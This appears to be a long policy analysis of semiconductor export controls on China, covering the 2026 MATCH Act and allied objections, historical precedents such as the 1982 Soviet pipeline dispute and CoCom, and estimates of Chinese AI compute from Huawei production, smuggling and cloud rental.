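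Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In testimony that bore on her question, Huang disclosed that Trump had telephoned him twice while Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

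Nvidia had changed its stated position by then, probably because of the scandal rather than any new evidence about the chips. Huang's statement promised full compliance with whatever policy the government chose, and Banks remarked with some irritation that Huang now said he supported a bill Nvidia had lobbied against. Scott endorsed the three measures on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to enter the defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

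### What chip sales do to an ally asked to give up tools

Washington was taking a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's H200 sales while it was asking the Netherlands to forgo DUV sales. IO+ reports that Dutch critics complain that American companies keep getting exemptions despite Washington's talk of national security, and that they cite Nvidia as the example.

The Dutch government has objected on different grounds. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", on the principle that each country sets its own export rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. That objection would apply even if Nvidia had never sold China a chip. There is therefore good evidence that commentators hold the grievance about double standards, but little so far that officials do, though officials may have reasons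 not to raise it in public.

The chip sales still weaken Washington's case on its merits. Huang argues for selling because he thinks the world's AI should run on American technology. A Chinese developer who can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy Huawei's, so the sales hold back a rival. ASML makes the same argument about scanners. If American officials accept it for the H200, they have to explain to Dutch officials why it doesn't hold for DUV scanners.

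There is a decent case for restricting chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. A chip supplies a fixed amount of compute and becomes obsolete in a few years, whereas a scanner can print chips for decades. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the House committee's senior Democrat, drew this distinction in 2025 when he said that selling China the machines made even less sense than selling it the chips. But unlike the administration, he opposed both kinds of sale.

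The sales also weaken the effect of an ally's restraint. The Netherlands gives up revenue so that China will have less compute, but China's compute falls by less if its companies can buy some of it from Nvidia. Washington's CoCom partners faced a similar problem when Washington, the strictest member, made two-fifths of the requests for exceptions, although the partners at least had a vote on those.

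The defence bill would remove part of the grievance by restricting Nvidia and ASML in one law. But the H200 could still be licensed case by case, though Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. A Dutch minister could still ask why the US should keep its exception when the Netherlands may lose its own.

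## Can Washington compel its allies to hold the line?

When an allied government will not stop a sale, Washington can claim authority over the foreign firm and forbid the sale. The MATCH Act would set a deadline after which Washington would do this to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The Reagan administration made a similar claim in 1982 over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline and dropped it within five months.

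### The Siberian pipeline

The Soviet Union was building a pipeline about 4,450 kilometres long, from Urengoy in Siberia to its western border, to sell gas to Western Europe. European banks lent much of the money, and European firms had orders for the pipe, turbines and compressors. On 29 December 1981, two weeks after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan suspended exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

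The ban stopped General Electric (GE) from supplying rotors, the spinning cores of the pipeline's turbines, to the British, West German and Italian firms building turbines to its designs. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a licence to make the same rotors. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The extension applied even to contracts already signed, and according to ChinaTalk, Reagan made it with little consultation.

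The European governments sympathised with Reagan over Poland but rejected his claim to authority over their firms. Britain forbade the turbine maker John Brown and three other companies to obey him, using a 1980 law that Parliament had passed to resist American antitrust cases. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. Italy told its state-owned turbine maker to honour its contract, and West Germany encouraged its firms to deliver without ordering them to.

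Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, refused to deliver ground sensors for seismic surveys because the buyer would send them to the Soviet Union. In September 1982 a judge in The Hague ordered it to deliver them, holding that international law gave the United States no authority over a Dutch company in such a case.

The Commerce Department barred firms that supplied the Soviet gas pipeline from receiving American oil and gas equipment. This hurt some of them but did not stop the deliveries. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, 148 days after extending them to companies abroad, and cited an allied agreement to study and tighten trade policy towards the East. France denied that it had agreed to anything. Soviet gas reached French customers through the new route at the start of 1984.

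Reagan also had trouble defending the ban because the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. He had ended his predecessor's grain embargo in 1981, and in July 1982, a month after extending the pipeline ban, he renewed the grain agreement for another year. European leaders could fairly say that he was asking their workers to bear a cost he had spared American farmers. ChinaTalk argues that they also wanted the gas for security, because it would reduce their dependence on OPEC oil. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to break existing contracts through export controls imposed for foreign policy reasons.

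### Satellites without American parts

Foreign firms can also avoid American controls by not using American parts. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped investigate. Members of Congress concluded that the companies had taught China how to improve its rockets, and a 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the dual-use list to the munitions list.

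The munitions rules have no minimum share of American content, so a single listed part can bring a whole foreign satellite under American licensing. Washington would not license launches from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore designed a satellite without listed American parts and sold several to Chinese operators, which launched them on Chinese rockets.

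The American share of world satellite sales fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. The controls probably don't explain most of this fall, though their critics often cite it. The 1998 share was unusually high because American firms had just built most of the 66-satellite Iridium telephone network. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, and the collapse of telecommunications stocks soon afterwards cut orders for commercial satellites everywhere. Operators worldwide order only a few dozen large communications satellites in a good year, so a handful of contracts can move the share by several points.

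China was also a small customer. American firms could have lost much more business elsewhere, because the controls caused delays and paperwork that made buyers in friendly countries prefer a European supplier. This effect is hard to separate from ordinary competition.

The satellites that Alcatel's successor advertised as free of listed American parts also turned out to contain some. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics maker, agreed to an $8 million penalty after the State Department found that it had exported listed parts without licences, including some that ended up in these satellites. The following year the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list.

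### The December 2024 rule

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is much harder to avoid than the satellite controls, because a company cannot escape it just by replacing the American parts in a product. Washington applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although it made the chips in Taiwan and Huawei had been one of its largest customers. TSMC's fabs could not run without American machines, and Taiwan's government did not tell it to defy the rule.

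In July 2024, news reports said Washington was considering the same treatment for ASML and Tokyo Electron, and both firms' shares fell sharply. The Dutch government soon wrote its own restriction on ASML's mid-range immersion scanners and so took over their licensing from Washington.

The Commerce Department's rule of 2 December 2024 covers listed types of chipmaking tool bound for China, wherever their makers are based. It treats nearly every chip in the world as American, so a foreign tool containing one ordinary controller chip can need an American licence. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could avoid the rule by changing suppliers only if it found chips from a factory that used no American equipment.

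But the department exempted tools exported from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Toolmakers in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. Washington justified the exemption by pointing to the partners' own controls, though Japan and the Netherlands, the two partners that mattered most, did not begin to match the new US controls until the following spring.

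An exempt government kept the authority to license its own firms in return for using that authority roughly as Washington wanted. This suited the Dutch government, which could tell parliament that Dutch officials made the decisions. It also suited Washington, which did not have to test whether ASML would obey a US order that the Dutch government rejected.

The bargain's weakness was that it had no agreed standard. Neither government had to stop the servicing of machines in China's advanced fabs or block all sales to named Chinese companies, and most of the gaps between their rules and the American ones remained. The MATCH Act's sponsors want to replace this loose bargain with conditions and a deadline.

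### What the MATCH Act would require

Three texts preceded the version that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the 2026 defence bill. The House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dates from 2 April, and the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) dates from 13 April. Later that month Representative Michael Baumgartner, the lead House sponsor, offered a replacement, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

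All three would create two kinds of restriction. The first applies to certain tools anywhere in China and other "countries of concern", which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The main test is whether any of those countries makes a comparable tool in high volume. The original House bill also lists some tools that officials would have to include:

- all immersion DUV scanners, however precise they are
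- tools that etch or fill the vertical connections through a silicon chip, which high-bandwidth memory needs
- cryogenic etchers
- machines that deposit cobalt

The second restriction applies to particular Chinese factories and covers far more than those tools. An allied firm would need a licence to sell such a factory anything under American jurisdiction, however ordinary. The original House bill covers advanced fabs, all facilities of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong (a Chinese foundry), and every Chinese toolmaker. It even covers companies that have joint research agreements with them. Foreign-owned fabs already operating in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt as long as they stay foreign-owned.

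American diplomats would start negotiating with the allies on the day the bill became law. At the deadline, officials would report to Congress on whether the allies had adopted the same controls or others with "the same practical effect". If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to exports from those countries. An ally could later get those controls lifted by matching them, but Washington would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had relaxed its rules. Both House texts would expire after five years.

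| | House bill (2 April) | Senate bill (13 April) | House substitute (20 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest single extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for the listed tools | Refuse | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Licences for servicing | Refuse | Refuse | Required, with no fixed answer |
| What triggers American controls | No certificate that all allies have matched | A certificate that a particular ally has not matched | No certificate that all allies have matched |

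ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate versions the same in substance and different mainly in tone, since the Senate bill favours "positive incentives". But the difference in the last row could matter. Under the House text, American controls take effect automatically unless officials certify that every ally has complied. Under the Senate text, officials must first certify that a particular ally has not complied, that diplomacy has failed, and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could decline to make that last finding, and the controls on that ally would not take effect.

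The substitute is gentler on allies in most respects, but it also protects American toolmakers. An extension would not be allowed to harm their technological lead over allied competitors. Under another clause, nothing in the Act directs officials to adopt American controls that allied rules don't match in practice.

The version in the defence bill seems to combine the Senate's deadline with the substitute's softer terms for servicing. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days, and that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of being banned outright. The practical effect of this change would depend on how many applications officials approve.

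If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027. The Netherlands would have met a 150-day limit with its controls of April 2025, but Japan's would have missed it by 27 days. In 2023 both countries took roughly twice as long as the bill would allow. They would also have to do more this time, because neither has clear legal power to stop its engineers from helping a Chinese fab make commercial chips.

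Washington might not need the disputed FDPR to enforce the Act. Both House texts and the Senate bill let officials restrict the use of essential components already under American jurisdiction. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV scanners in San Diego. The United States could block Cymer from exporting them for use in scanners bound for China, which would be an ordinary control on exports from American territory. The European firms that built turbines around GE's rotors were in a similar position in 1982, except that they had a French source for the part. ASML may have an alternative too, since the Japanese firm Gigaphoton also makes these light sources, but Gigaphoton would also be subject to the Act.

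### The sponsors' case

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, lead the Senate bill. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), published by his office, Ricketts argues that Beijing can easily use front companies to evade controls on named companies, and that stricter American rules put "American companies last". A countrywide ban would remove the need to work out who really owns each fab. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says allied suppliers have been able to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

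Fairness to American toolmakers is a better argument for the restrictions on named factories than for the countrywide ban on immersion scanners. Allied firms did replace American suppliers at the named factories, but no American company makes immersion scanners. The argument for the countrywide ban is security, because a scanner that goes to a plant making older chips may end up making advanced ones.

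Supporters also think a law would be harder to trade away than Commerce Department rules, which an administration can change whenever it wants something from Beijing, as the H20 and H200 sales showed. ChinaTalk compares the bill with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept arms sales to Taiwan out of President Carter's negotiations with China. A president could tell Beijing that Congress did not let him relax the controls. But officials would still decide how strictly to read the law, and Beijing might retaliate whichever branch had acted.

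ChinaTalk is more doubtful about the servicing restrictions. Some experts think China's restricted machines would stop working within a year without foreign maintenance. But ASML's and Tokyo Electron's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese, and many would probably stay and do the same work for the fabs at higher pay. Parts are a more serious problem for the fabs. A DUV scanner's laser wears out, and Chinese suppliers such as RSLaser may not yet match Cymer or Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk still expects the Act to hinder Chinese chipmaking, though by less than its strongest supporters predict.

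### The allied response

The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November 2026, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). A week later, parliament had rallied behind the government and ASML (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

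Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. "We decide our own national security policy," he said (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). His government had hoped that joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and needed no further pressure. In November he had said that talks with the Americans were going well, but the Nvidia scandal then strengthened lawmakers who wanted tighter controls.

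The Dutch object mainly to Washington making the decision, so the Netherlands could still adopt some of the same restrictions itself, as it did with ASML's mid-range scanners in 2024. Sjoerdsma also said that companies decide which countries they export to, which is hard to reconcile with the Dutch government's existing refusal to license ASML's sales of EUV machines to China.

The European Commission has taken a similar position. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said at the start of December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

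One of the EU's two legal tools for resisting is its Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with certain listed American sanctions, much as Britain's order did in 1982. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list. In 2018 it added the sanctions that Trump had restored on Iran, but large companies such as the French oil firm Total and the Danish shipping line Maersk left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. A similar order to ASML would expose the company to penalties whichever government it obeyed.

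The EU's newer tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, has been in force since December 2023. It lets the EU respond with tariffs, investment limits or exclusion from public contracts when another country uses trade measures to force a change of policy. Most member governments would have to agree that the MATCH Act counted as coercion, and they would then risk their own trade to protect ASML's sales in China. The instrument was designed to deter, so it may be more useful while Congress is still deciding whether to pass the act.

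Japan has at least as many firms at risk, since the Act would affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. In earlier rounds it negotiated quietly and then wrote rules that did not name China. It also benefited in April when the sponsors dropped Tokyo Electron's cryogenic etchers from the countrywide ban. Japan would probably prefer a quiet agreement on servicing to an open dispute with the United States, which guarantees its defence.

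### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not law on 8 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* (2026). In July the Senate's defence bill was due to include it, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Senate Democrats were then holding up the defence bill over its cost and the war with Iran. Conservative groups pressed House leaders to keep the chip measures. Semafor reported that the White House opposed those measures.

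Senator Tim Scott removed the last committee obstacle on 3 December, and Congress was due to vote later that month. On 8 December, however, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had warned that the MATCH Act might be left out. He thought it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend the text in time, but he still expected enough support for restricting technology exports to China. A delay would give Dutch and Japanese diplomats more time to bargain, but the new Congress would have to start over with a new bill, and Republicans would no longer control both houses.

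Waiting also weakens the policy, because Chinese fabs can stockpile immersion scanners in the meantime. They have known since April 2026 that they might lose access, and the deadline would give them at least another 150 days to buy. The Act requires officials to explain how they will prevent stockpiling only if they ask for an extension.

### When has pressure worked?

Washington has had more success in compelling foreign firms than in compelling foreign governments.

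| Case | Allied government | Firms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | Ordered or encouraged delivery | Delivered | Washington withdrew the ban |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987 | Tightened its own law | Set up internal checks | Congress narrowed its sanctions |
| Iran sanctions, 2018 | EU forbade compliance | Most large firms left Iran | Washington largely got its way |
| Chips for Huawei, 2020 | Taiwan did not resist | TSMC stopped supplying | Huawei lost its main foundry |
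| Dutch scanners, 2023–24 | Took over the licensing | Applied to The Hague | Dutch rules matched the American one |
| Chipmaking tools, 2024–25 | Japan and the Netherlands added controls | Followed national rules | Partial alignment |

A firm usually obeys when it would lose more from American penalties than from giving up the forbidden sale. This explains why European governments could not keep their companies in Iran, and why TSMC gave up Huawei. The pipeline contractors, by contrast, had large contracts, could get some of the American technology elsewhere, and had governments willing to order them to deliver or to share the blame. ASML looks more like TSMC than like those contractors, because it needs American components and sells about four times as much outside China as in it.

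Allied governments have been more willing to adopt a restriction when they could present it as their own. Japan and Norway tightened their laws in 1987 partly to avert sanctions, and the Netherlands took back control of its scanner licences by matching an American rule. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, Reagan applied the ban first and offered no such way out. The MATCH Act gives allies time to negotiate and a way to end American controls, which should make a repeat of that dispute less likely.

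ChinaTalk adds that the bill follows years of talks, and that the Netherlands and Japan have tacitly accepted some use of American jurisdiction against smuggling. It also argues that the pipeline mattered to Europe's security, whereas the Act threatens only particular companies. This overstates the difference, because ASML is the largest company in the Netherlands and Dutch ministers are treating the right to license its exports as a matter of sovereignty.

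If the bill passes in the form Faisal describes, the Dutch government will probably protest and then require its own licences for servicing. It could still decide applications more generously than Washington would, and the two governments would then argue over whether Dutch licences had "the same practical effect". American officials would depend partly on the Dutch government to tell them which machines ASML's engineers were repairing, and it would have little reason to look hard for violations of a rule it had adopted under threat.

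Washington's own chip sales make the threat less persuasive, as grain sales did in 1982. An open break would be more likely if an administration that opposed the Act used it to extract tariffs or investment from the allies. The Dutch government would then find it harder to present the restriction as its own, and ASML and its suppliers would have more reason to replace American components.

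## How much does a leaking embargo still achieve?

No technology embargo since 1949 has stopped every sale. Whether a leaking embargo is still worthwhile depends on which of three goals the participating countries have.

The most ambitious goal of an embargo is total denial, which means the target never gets as much of the technology as it needs. A single leak defeats the embargo if the target's engineers can copy one stolen sample, but a target that needs a hundred thousand units will still be well short after a small leak.

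A more modest goal is a lasting lag, in which the target gets the technology years late. The embargo's effect is the actual gap between the two sides' first use of it, minus the gap there would have been without an embargo. Analysts can often estimate the actual gap, but nobody can observe the other one.

An embargo's least ambitious goal is to raise the target's costs. The target still gets what it wants, but it pays higher prices, spoils more materials, uses more electricity, or diverts engineers and spies from other work.

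### What the Soviet Union obtained

In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's Directorate T, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology. The French code-named him Farewell and shared the documents with Washington. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, American officials learned from the documents what the Soviets most wanted and could in some cases supply them with sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

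The Office of the Secretary of Defense also used the documents in a public paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It describes two Soviet programmes. In the first, a commission of defence-industry ministers gathered requests from weapons designers and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), East European spy services and the foreign trade ministry. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for this ($1.4 billion by the Pentagon's valuation). One request, marked "most critical", was for memory components for a cruise missile's computer, with a spending limit of 170,000 rubles.

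From 1976 to 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. Nearly 300 of Directorate T's roughly 1,000 officers worked abroad, so Lind and Mastanduno overstate its reach when they describe a thousand agents operating worldwide. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom had to collect scientific information, and it probably met more requests than the KGB for several important industries. The Pentagon estimated that about 90% of the documents collected were unclassified, including NASA studies that helped Soviet engineers design their own space shuttle.

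The second programme bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories, often through private traders. Between the early 1970s and early 1980s it acquired more than 2,500 pieces of chipmaking equipment, and the Pentagon thought as many as 100 million finished chips might be reaching the Soviet bloc each year. American officials had identified more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 companies. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, but the Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

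The embargo therefore failed to cut the Soviet Union off from chips completely, and a leak too small to supply a whole economy can still be enough for its armed forces. A CIA paper of April 1982, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), estimated that the equipment and know-how the Soviet Union had acquired, if combined, could meet all of its military's needs for high-quality microelectronics but only half of the country's total needs. Soviet planners supplied the military first, so civilian industry bore most of the shortage.

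Still, collectors met only about a third of the commission's requests each year, in full or in part. The Pentagon took this as a strong sign that Western controls and security had some effect. The evidence is weaker than that, because a request unmet in one year could be met in a later one, and the number of requests was growing by about 15% a year.

### Who estimated the Soviet lag, and why they might shade it

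American officials produced the best-known estimates, and most had a stake in the answer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites one by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, and another by John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director. A third comes from a secret 1983 intelligence estimate, excerpted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. The table lists them with the Pentagon's 1985 figure.

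| Year | Who made it | Estimate | Possible reason to shade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Mountain | Controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years | He ran the controls |
| 1982 | McMahon | About 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had came through their intelligence services | He wanted companies to guard against spies |
| 1983 | American intelligence agencies | Technology for future Soviet weapons was about five years behind, and some computing up to 15 | Analysts may prefer overrating an enemy to underrating it |
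| 1985 | The Pentagon, probably with CIA drafting | The Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 | The administration wanted tighter controls |

McMahon's 75% is a share of what the Soviets had acquired, not of what they wanted or of the technology they used, and it includes material that intelligence officers collected openly. The 1985 paper similarly reports that the intelligence services met 60–70% of all fulfilled requests and about 90% of those that Soviet officials valued most. Export licensing is still relevant despite these figures, because intelligence officers also arranged illegal purchases through traders.

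Mountain's estimate of the lead is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's, which was about 11 years in 1975 and about 5 in 1985. If the lead fell steadily between those dates, it was about 9 years in 1978, well above Mountain's two to five. The two may have measured different things, since a CIA document from the 1980s put the gap in military uses of microelectronics below the gap in microelectronics itself. They also had different incentives. Mountain had reason to show that controls were worth keeping, while the Pentagon's paper supported a campaign to tighten them, and a shrinking lead was the better argument for that.

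The paper went out with that campaign in mind. Robert Gates, then head of the CIA's analysts, sent copies to the Heritage Foundation and a Senate aide on the day of its release (Gates 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). He hinted at who had written it by remarking that readers might "find the graphics and style familiar". Many of its figures came from Soviet officials reporting on their own success. They estimated, for example, that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of work on radar. The paper acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings but judged these estimates conservative.

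Dates of first use are harder to distort. According to *Soviet Computer Technology*, the CIA did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, at least nine years after the first American commercial one. This suggests a long lag in the most advanced machines even while the average gap was closing. The intelligence agencies were unsure how much Western technology had contributed. According to the CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development*, they were reanalysing the question for their next estimate.

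### Could Soviet industry use what it got?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Factory managers had to meet quotas, and installing an unfamiliar machine could make them miss those quotas. Soviet engineers often copied Western products, but by the time they had reproduced a production line, Western firms were using newer technology. Soviet buyers also competed with one another. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer and bid up its price.

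The Pentagon's paper attributed Soviet dependence on Western technology to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West. But it also concluded that the Soviet Union was far better at absorbing that technology than officials had believed, and that more than 5,000 military research projects a year were benefiting from it. The Soviet Union seems to have absorbed Western technology much better in the arms industry, which had the best engineers and priority for equipment, than in the civilian economy.

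CoCom's own effect is hard to isolate because the lag that analysts estimated combined the weakness of Soviet industry, the delay the embargo caused and the time the Soviets regained through theft. A five-year lag could mean that the embargo added five years and theft recovered them, or that neither had much effect. The embargo also contributed to the weakness of Soviet industry by helping to isolate its engineers from foreign suppliers.

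One way to separate them is to look at industries where the West sold freely. The economist Philip Hanson found that the Soviet chemical industry stayed dependent on foreign suppliers even after large legal imports of Western plant. In one case, Soviet managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three counterclockwise turns. A lasting lag could therefore arise without an embargo. The comparison is rough, though, because chemical plants change more slowly than chips. Hanson still thought CoCom had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power.

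There is better evidence that an embargo makes production slower and more wasteful. The 1982 CIA paper judged that, without the American grinding machines, the Soviets could probably have made good enough missile bearings on their own machines over a long period by rejecting an abnormally large share of them. A complete embargo on grinders would therefore have delayed the Soviets and wasted metal, but it probably would not have kept them from building accurate missiles.

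### How much computing power China has

AI chips are more like the goods in the Soviet bulk programme than the samples that designers wanted to copy. A developer needs many chips to train a frontier model, so an embargo can leak and still matter. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

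SMIC, which makes the most advanced of these, doesn't publish its yield, the share of its advanced chips that work. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. But a teardown found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip that year, contained dies made by TSMC, so the figure may not reflect SMIC's production alone.

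Epoch AI infers from Huawei's designs that yield is still a problem. The 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. If 40% of the large dies work, about 58% of the small ones would at the same defect rate. SMIC would then get more usable silicon from each wafer, but each Huawei chip would contain less silicon.

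SMIC's best process in mass production also fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch expects that twofold gap to last until 2030.

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia made 4.5 million and will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100 equivalents, its 2026 output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute. The main limit is memory, as the breakdown of Huawei's 2026 chips shows.

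| Chip | Number | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

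The supply of SMIC dies is probably a looser limit. The Ascend 950s in the table need about 2.1 million working dies. A standard wafer has room for roughly 140 dies, so even if only one in five worked, SMIC would need about 6,000 wafers a month. Large fabs process tens of thousands a month.

Compute from Huawei's chips also costs more. If an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, its peak arithmetic costs a buyer 3.4 times as much per unit as that of Nvidia's B300, though its memory speed costs about the same. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many together. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, one such system, the CloudMatrix 384, uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment.

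### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers may have supplied China with as much compute as Huawei will produce in a good year. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

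If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That is consistent with the 10% share, since firms have sold about 20 million worldwide since 2022.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which don't count towards China's share. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. Adding these to the chips inside China would give Chinese developers access to about 13% of the world's AI compute at the low end and about 55% at the high end. The high figure is an upper bound, and the true figure is probably much lower because American cloud firms have many other customers. But the range is too wide for anyone outside the cloud firms to tell whether renting is a minor leak or the largest one.

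ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington won't know the answer until it makes cloud firms identify their customers. A cloud provider at least keeps control of the machines it rents out and can cut a customer off, which no government can do to someone using smuggled chips.

Epoch calculates that Huawei would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's compute in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as China's domestic supply that year, because its chips would do far less computation per gigabyte than Nvidia's.

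### Do the controls speed up Chinese innovation?

Lind and Mastanduno suggest that export controls may be accelerating China's progress by making chips scarce. Their main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1's performance rivalled that of OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had used fewer and weaker chips. Nvidia then lost $600 billion in market value in one day. Lind and Mastanduno also point to Chinese firms that write more efficient training code and combine different makes of chip, and to Huawei's research centre for chipmaking equipment, which employs about 30,000 people.

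Controls have given Huawei customers. In 2024 it reportedly made 200,000 AI chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By late 2026 Nvidia expected no revenue from licensed AI chips in China, and Huawei's output was more than seven times its 2024 level. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. American controls are only part of the reason, since Beijing also discouraged firms from buying Nvidia's H20.

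The opposing view is that all this activity still leaves China with much less compute than it would otherwise have. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, not Chinese ones, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Efficient methods also spread, since DeepSeek published many of its own and American developers could use them on far more chips.

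The two views are mostly about different things. Controls appear to have increased the Chinese industry's share of its home market and pushed it to work harder on efficiency, while reducing the total compute available to Chinese developers. Epoch's forecasts favour the second view until 2030. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch expects them to stay three to four years behind. Huawei hopes to narrow the gap with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of logic, but the first AI chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's own stacked design.

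The argument that controls speed up China's own development is stronger for the years after 2030. China is much better at absorbing foreign technology than the Soviet Union was, as its solar and battery industries show. An embargo that Soviet factories could not have overcome even with stolen goods may only delay China's success.

### What is a lag of a few years worth?

A five-year Soviet lag in microelectronics mattered because weapons took many years to develop and then stayed in service for decades. Western documents could shorten an advanced Soviet weapons project by up to two years, a small part of the weapon's life.

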